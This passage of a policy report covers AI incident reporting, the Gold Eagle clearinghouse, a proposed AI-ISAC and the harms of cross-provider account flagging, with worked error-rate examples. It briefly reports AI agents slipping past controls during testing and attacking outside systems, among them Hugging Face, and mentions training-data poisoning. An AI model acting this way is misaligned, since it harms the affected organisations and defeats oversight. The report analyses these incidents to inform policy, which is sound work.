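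Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, in Cybersecurity Dive, described a narrower request by the task force, that regulators not punish companies whose defences had been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Reuters' coverage of the task force's November 12 meeting also mentioned legal fears only in connection with critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and listed Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers separately.

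Under the narrower version, a bank that an agent breaks into could report the attack without worrying that its regulator would fine it for poor security. The agent's developer, which usually holds the full log, would get no such protection. Two of the three accounts favour the narrower version, which is also easier to defend because the public loses less by forgiving a victim than by forgiving the company whose product did the damage. Under either version, the task force can only encourage agencies to hold back, and it can't stop a state or a customer from suing.

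### Gold Eagle and the flood of software flaws

The federal channel that offers companies the most in return handles software flaws, not incident reports. Advanced models can now find flaws much faster than people can fix them. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a clearinghouse, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it together.

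Suppose models at two AI companies find the same flaw in a free program that hospitals use and volunteers maintain. Without coordination, the volunteers get two reports, possibly along with dozens of false alarms from other people's models. Gold Eagle's staff are supposed to check that the flaw is real, merge the duplicate reports and decide how urgent the flaw is. They pass the report on through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for this purpose. Government and industry engineers then help with the repair, and operators of important systems receive advice on which patches to install first.

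A senior official said the aim was to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", Hadas Gold of CNN reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The White House declined to name the participating companies.

Joining is voluntary. Companies that report an attack in progress must still use the existing channels, as Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The firm advises participants to check whether the 2015 Act protects what they send, because the law has repeatedly come close to expiring. Wiley Rein suggests that the terms of participation could offer protection instead.

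Critics objected to a state-run clearinghouse before it started. *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a policy group at Georgia Tech, argues that such a body invites groupthink and regulatory capture, and gives officials a view of companies' private algorithms and weights. It argues that the decentralised system, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, is better. Its example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave outside organisations direct access to the company's Mythos models so that they could find flaws.

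Decentralised disclosure has worked well for decades, but mostly with humans finding the flaws. It has no obvious way to detect that five AI models have reported the same one. The critics make a stronger case against concentrating reports in one place, though theft of those reports is a greater danger than officials seeing too much. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any spy agency, and Microsoft's much smaller early-warning programme was suspected of leaking in 2025.

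### A new center or the existing ones?

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC, a center for sharing information about AI security threats. DHS was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then quickly warn other businesses.

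In February 2026 the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called it "pre-decisional" and gave no date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Wiley Rein's September survey of new federal, state and private channels for flaws found by AI doesn't mention the plan.

Andersen worried that the government might duplicate something companies already have, or design the center so badly that the industry builds a parallel one. The second has partly happened, as companies proposed the SAFE scheme and a standards body while the memo circulated.

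IT-ISAC argues that AI doesn't need its own ISAC because it is only one of the tools attackers use. Phishing is another, and nobody has proposed an ISAC for it. An existing center can look at the whole attack, and each industry's center knows how a threat affects its own members. IT-ISAC adds that nothing prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI threats today. That point is hard to rebut, because a new center would not make officials more willing to declassify intelligence.

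The case for a new body is stronger when the AI model itself is the target. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend an AI-ISAC through which leading developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about attackers who secretly corrupt models, mainly through their training data. A warning about poisoned training data is urgent for a handful of developers but of little use to a hospital's security team. Those developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, though, which says it is exploring ways to share with governments. Adding officials to that channel would probably be faster than building a center, provided that companies outside the Forum could join too.

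CISA would normally manage a body like this, but it has no seat in the Super Intelligence Force's leadership. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the announcement, even though the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's work with operators of critical infrastructure. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could struggle in that work without CISA. The worry is reasonable because CISA has worked with these operators for years, while the task force started in October with none of those contacts of its own.

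CISA isn't completely excluded, since it helps run Gold Eagle and co-wrote the October practices on control incidents. It was also short of staff in February, so including it fully might not have added much capacity. Still, a water company that discovers an AI agent in its systems could now plausibly call CISA, the task force, its industry's ISAC or the FBI, and it would help if one of them were clearly in charge.

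### How much should companies have to report?

GovAI's brief, published on September 18, 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.
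5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum took nearly the opposite view on near misses in May, before the summer's incidents. It wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents by concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with input from the companies that would have to report. It expects vague definitions to produce inconsistent reports because companies will interpret them differently. It also warns that short deadlines can require companies to finish analyzing the cause too soon, which leads to unreliable reports or an unrealistic burden.

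GovAI can answer the first point by citing the incidents of 2026. Reporting laws were already in force in several places, but the public learned about the incidents from outside researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the warning signs its staff saw in late May, and no European law clearly did. The FMF would reply that companies should share such warnings voluntarily. OpenAI could have done so in May, but the public does not know whether it did.

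Whether governments would receive too many reports, as the FMF fears, depends on how a near miss is defined. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a thousand of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed in July contained a near miss. Anthropic would file 141 reports, which one official could review in about seven weeks at two hours each. A looser definition that caught one run in twenty would produce about 7,000 reports, enough to occupy nearly eight officials for a year. A narrow rule therefore looks workable, such as one covering only cases in which an agent got past a control and reached a system outside the company.

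The warning about deadlines has an established solution, which is to split reporting into a quick first notice and a fuller report later. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator of serious events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and then have 60 days to file a written report. Under the European code, a developer similarly sends a first report within days, updates it regularly while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California requires little more than a date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and 15 days is ample for that.

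### Evidence from other industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams. They found that a system can aim to help an industry learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for them, but seldom does both. Each aim calls for a different design. A pilot who expects a fine won't volunteer a mistake, so a voluntary scheme run by the agency that imposes fines gets few reports. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may need two systems.

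Aviation is an example of how governments can protect people who report safety problems. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot fine anybody, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

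By this standard, the Super Intelligence Force is badly designed for learning. Michael is building its early-warning system, while Ferguson, another of its leaders, runs an agency that can sue companies over unsafe products. A developer's lawyer would hesitate to send that group a candid account of a near miss. GovAI's own list has a milder version of this tension, because its safe harbor encourages openness while its independent investigations could produce evidence for a lawsuit. Legislators could separate learning from enforcement by sending reports of near misses to a body without enforcement powers and reports of serious harm to a regulator.

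Wei and Heim also found that it helps to collect reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. In a study of aircraft striking wildlife, about 91% of strikes reached the FAA's reporting systems, most through one main system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% from other sources.

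Current AI laws rely mainly on developers to report incidents. California's system also lets the public report them, which is sensible, since Hugging Face, outside researchers and a testing contractor all knew things in 2026 that the developers didn't. But some of the victims in 2026 hadn't noticed anything, so they couldn't have filed a report.

Public databases that rely on volunteers to submit incidents are no substitute for required reporting to governments. Wei and Heim say these databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Eight of the nine industries they studied had something beyond such databases.

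Laws that cover only the largest models also miss a growing part of the problem. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's rules by calling for independent reporting on open models and AI agents as well. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can download could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that applies only to frontier developers would not require anyone to report such a worm unless its maker was one of them. Extending the duty would be difficult, because a person running a malicious model at home is unlikely to report it.

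### Reporting between governments

Incidents cross borders easily. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Australia directly, with no international body involved. The UN's AI advisory group has called for a global reporting system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news stories, so it misses any that journalists haven't reported. International reporting is much further ahead in nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

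The most notable new arrangement for AI is between the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 meeting to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the next round of talks is planned for November. Delo argues that getting the information is the harder problem, because leading companies in both countries don't give their governments what the channel would need.

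If an American developer's AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, the developer might know within a week. But it would have no legal duty to tell the US government, which might then have nothing to pass on to China. If the hospital noticed first, the Chinese government could ask the US government whose agent it was, and US officials would have to ask each developer in turn. With a federal reporting duty and a reliable way to trace agents, the exchange might take a day.

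China's government can compel companies much more easily, but several agencies share oversight of AI and none specialises in AI safety. Delo adds that many of the best experts work in research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models or logs. The US government is hardly better equipped. Its main AI testing center has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

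Each side will also suspect the other's messages. American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, and Chinese state hackers have used American models for spying. A warning from Beijing about a rogue agent could look like an attempt to learn how an American model works. Both governments might find it easiest to start by sharing facts that reveal little, such as the time of an intrusion, the network addresses involved, and whether the agent is still running.

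## What happens to people and firms whose details are shared?

A warning to another company or the police can name someone who has done nothing wrong. AI providers publish almost nothing about what happens to accounts they report to each other. The closest evidence comes from social media, gaming and file-storage companies, which have shared information about accounts and files for years.

### How Lantern handles a suspect

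The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against child sexual abuse online, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. When a member company finds abuse on its own service, it can send the other members a signal. The signal can be a web address, an account detail, a keyword, a prompt for an AI model, or the hash of an image, which lets a company recognise a copy without anyone passing the image on.

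According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, someone at the sending company must check each signal before uploading it and tag it with the type of abuse. Each recipient must then investigate on its own service and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Lantern has no automatic bans. In one case, Meta sent details about a man whom police were investigating, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales of abuse images. Block closed the accounts and reported them. Without Meta's information, it would have struggled to recognise what the payments were for.

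By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year.

| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Recipients reported acting against 31,504 accounts, though another page of the same report gives 31,485. Reporting was voluntary and only 26 companies took part, so the true number may be higher. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* put the 2024 figure at 102,082. The Tech Coalition says such changes partly reflect how companies track results, but also that members are sharing fewer account details and that some signals arrive too late to be useful.

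The Tech Coalition publishes no count of signals that turned out to be wrong. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but the coalition keeps only each one's type and deletion date. It is impossible to tell from these records how many had expired and how many were mistakes.

Lantern is a weaker precedent for AI providers than its size suggests. A company that receives a hash can check whether the matching file on its own service shows abuse, but an account detail is only an allegation about a person. AI providers' warnings about fraudsters or spies consist largely of account details and descriptions of behaviour, which make up a tiny part of what Lantern carries. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, so better evidence may come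 soon.

### A shared list of terrorist content, and its critics

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. If an attacker films a shooting, the first member to find the video adds its hash, and the others can search for copies, including slightly altered ones. The database contains no users' names, and each member decides what to do about a match.

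Civil liberties groups have nevertheless criticised the database for years. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called it an "invisible content cartel". One of their main arguments is that a hash identifies a video but not why somebody posted it. The same clip can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on a journalist's. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they can't find a wrong entry that removes a lawful video from many sites at once. Critics also objected that the original rules relied on a United Nations sanctions list dominated by Islamist groups.

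GIFCT has since added other material, such as attackers' manifestos. Its annual reports, including GIFCT (2025), now describe the database's contents and how they are classified. GIFCT (2024) also reports efforts to get more members to label hashes and give feedback on them. These changes partly answer the complaint about secrecy, but they help the journalist less, since she isn't a member and still has to appeal to each platform separately.

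Before Lantern launched, the Tech Coalition hired the consultancy BSR to assess the programme's risks to human rights. BSR warned that signals lose their context when they move between companies, and that a mistake could shut someone out of several services at once. It also warned that legal pressure might lead members to act on every signal automatically. The Tech Coalition responded with the requirement for separate reviews. Members also promised to refuse signals from governments and to disclose any government approach within 14 days. BSR recommended looking into outside audits and access for researchers once the programme had matured. The 2025 report describes further BSR reviews, on AI-generated images and on financial institutions, but no outside audit of the signals.

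### How one mistake becomes four bans

In the earlier calculation about four providers, sharing raised the chance that a guilty person would lose all their accounts. It can also raise that chance for an innocent person. Suppose four providers have the same ten million users, and each wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them at random and so bans 1,000 innocent people. If the providers share nothing, the chance that a given person loses all four accounts is 0.0001⁴, so this almost certainly happens to nobody.

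If four providers serve the same 10 million people, each independently flags 1 in 10,000 of them, and every provider automatically copies the others' flags, then anyone flagged by any provider loses access to all four. That is 10,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999⁴), or about 4,000 people.

Now suppose that each recipient reviews the flag independently and wrongly agrees with it one time in ten. A wrongly flagged person still loses the account at the provider that made the mistake, but loses the other three only if all three reviewers also get it wrong. The probability of that is 0.1³, so about four people lose all four services.

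That result assumes the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because they may all be reading the same evidence from the sender. Suppose a tenth of the wrong flags look convincing, and each reviewer upholds 90% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each reviewer still upholds about one wrong flag in ten, yet roughly 290 people lose everything. Reviewers who only have time to approve what they receive would barely help.

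| Arrangement | People who lose all four services | Wrongly closed accounts in total |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Almost certainly none | 4,000 |
| Automatic copying | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Review, 10% of wrong flags upheld, unrelated mistakes | 4 | 5,200 |
| Review, 10% upheld, some flags convincing to everyone | 290 | 5,200 |
| Hurried review, 90% upheld, unrelated mistakes | 2,900 | 14,800 |

Review also takes time. Each provider receives about 3,000 mistaken flags from the others, which would take one person about five months to review at 15 minutes each. Reviewing the correct flags would add to that. Careful reviewers will also reject some correct flags, so a few guilty people will keep their accounts.

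### A researcher who looks like an attacker

Mistakes are more likely to affect people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Suppose a bank hires a consultant to test its staff with fake phishing emails. She uses provider A's model to write them, and A warns provider B that an account is writing messages in a bank's name. Every detail of the warning is true. B checks its own records and finds her writing similar emails for another client, which seems to confirm the suspicion. B's review misses the mistake because her legitimate work produced both sets of evidence.

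If 2,000 of the ten million users do this kind of work and each provider wrongly flags a quarter of them, about eight would lose all four services even without sharing. With automatic copying, about 1,370 would lose all four, or two-thirds of the group.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help here, but asking the consultant or her client might settle the matter in a day. Providers can also vet such people in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face's defenders after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company. Being vetted by one provider normally doesn't carry over to others, so a warning should mention it. Otherwise, a provider that has never heard of the consultant will see only the phishing emails.

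### A firm with secrets in its prompts

In another invented case, a drug company asks a model how an unreleased compound might damage the nervous system, and a filter designed to detect chemical weapons flags the question. If the provider sends the prompt to a rival AI provider, it also reveals the compound's name. AI companies have interests in many industries. Google's parent company, for example, owns the drug discovery firm Isomorphic Labs.

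If a warning includes a company's confidential text, an appeal would restore the company's account but wouldn't make the text secret again. The only effective protection is to leave the text out of the warning, and customers can insist on this in their contracts. Private matching of customer lists wouldn't help a wrongly suspected company, because it hides only the customers whom nobody suspects.

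A ban on a firm also affects people who had no part in the problem. If one employee misuses the drug company's account and other providers copy the ban, hundreds of chemists could lose access to several providers at once. If the company sends a code for each employee, including that code in the warning would limit the harm if other providers could recognize it, but they probably can't.

### A user referred to police

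On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

An OpenAI vice president explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the account, and staff considered referring it to the police, but OpenAI decided it had not seen "credible and imminent planning". After the killer's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

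British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province alleges the reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders declined. No court has ruled on the allegation. O'Leary's account is consistent with it, since she described only the company's decision. The province also claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the killings, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the conversations. OpenAI has refused to disclose them, the province's attorney general says in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

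Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI has also loosened its criteria and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it refers a case. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. A warning to other AI companies would probably have achieved little, because they could only have closed more accounts.

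The looser criteria will also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Two cases show how differently referrals can turn out. A 25-year-old analyst who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend received eight years' probation, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian summary of a German newspaper report. In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the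 farmer's questions without ChatGPT's answers. Those answers could matter a great deal if, for example, the model suggested the violent details.

Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* relays two further objections. Police may make things worse when the user is having a mental health crisis. Someone could also pose as an enemy and type threats so that armed police raid the enemy's home. A referral based on sign-up details therefore needs a check that the account belongs to the person named.

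Human reviewers can also restore accounts that should stay closed. A woman suing OpenAI says its staff restored her stalker's account after the company's tools had flagged it for conversations about mass-casualty weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. Police later arrested the man over bomb threats and assault.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

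Limiting how recipients may use a warning helps the drug company, at least in principle. If they may use it only to protect their services, a rival's research staff have no right to read it. The drug company can't check that they don't, so it is safer to send less. Limits also matter for the consultant, because a list that starts with criminals can easily grow to include troublesome customers.

Sending evidence with each flag would have helped the Brazilian farmer, if the model's answers do support his case. The consultant needs the flag to include any innocent explanation the sender has considered. But in the drug company's case, the evidence itself must stay private. A sender could resolve this by describing the evidence in the warning, keeping the original for a few months, and answering a reviewer's questions about it.

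This calculation is the main argument against automatic bans, but a provider may have to act within minutes when an attack is in progress. It could then suspend the account until a person has reviewed the case. OpenAI now does something similar with ChatGPT users who look for child abuse material. They get a warning and lose access for 24 hours before facing longer restrictions. A 24-hour pause copied across four providers would lock out 4,000 innocent people, which is far better than banning them. Even a day's pause could be expensive for a firm that runs its customer service on the model.

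Expiry dates protect people who inherit a fraudster's old phone number, and they limit how long a mistake can follow the consultant. Flags about more serious dangers have to last longer. If OpenAI had shared a six-month flag on the Tumbler Ridge account, the flag would have expired before the attack. When children abuse other children, Lantern's rules instead require the sender to verify the case with extra care and send the signal only to the company it directly concerns.

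**Notice and appeal** are hard to provide when a ban starts with another company's warning. Even if B accepts the consultant's explanation, A's flag stays in the records of every other company that received it. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. American credit reporting law offers better protection. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it, the person can dispute the entry with that agency, and most negative entries disappear after seven years. AI providers could similarly name the source of a warning and require the sender to tell every recipient if it withdraws the warning.

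An appeal helps only if the company is willing to reverse its decision. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account, cutting off his email, photos and phone service. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

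Telling a suspect too early can also defeat an inquiry. Someone who learns of a warning may delete files, move to a provider that hasn't received it, or work out which card or address gave them away. In a child abuse case, the person may threaten the victim into silence. For similar reasons, American banks are forbidden to tell customers that they have reported them as suspicious. US wiretap law only delays notice. The people named in a wiretap order normally hear about it within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge allows longer. AI providers could adopt a similar limit and require someone outside the investigating team to approve any extension. They would still have to explain an immediate ban, and even a vague explanation can prompt a guilty person to start again elsewhere.

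An **outside audit** is the only one of these safeguards that would show whether the others work. An auditor could check 400 shared flags chosen at random. If 20 of them were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. Companies could then compare that rate with the effect of each rule, which Lantern's published numbers don't allow. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but it will decide which figures to include.

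An audit of flags and bans would still have missed the Tumbler Ridge decision, because the ban was correct and the dispute was over the choice not to call the police. The auditor would also need to examine a sample of the cases that reviewers considered referring and then closed.
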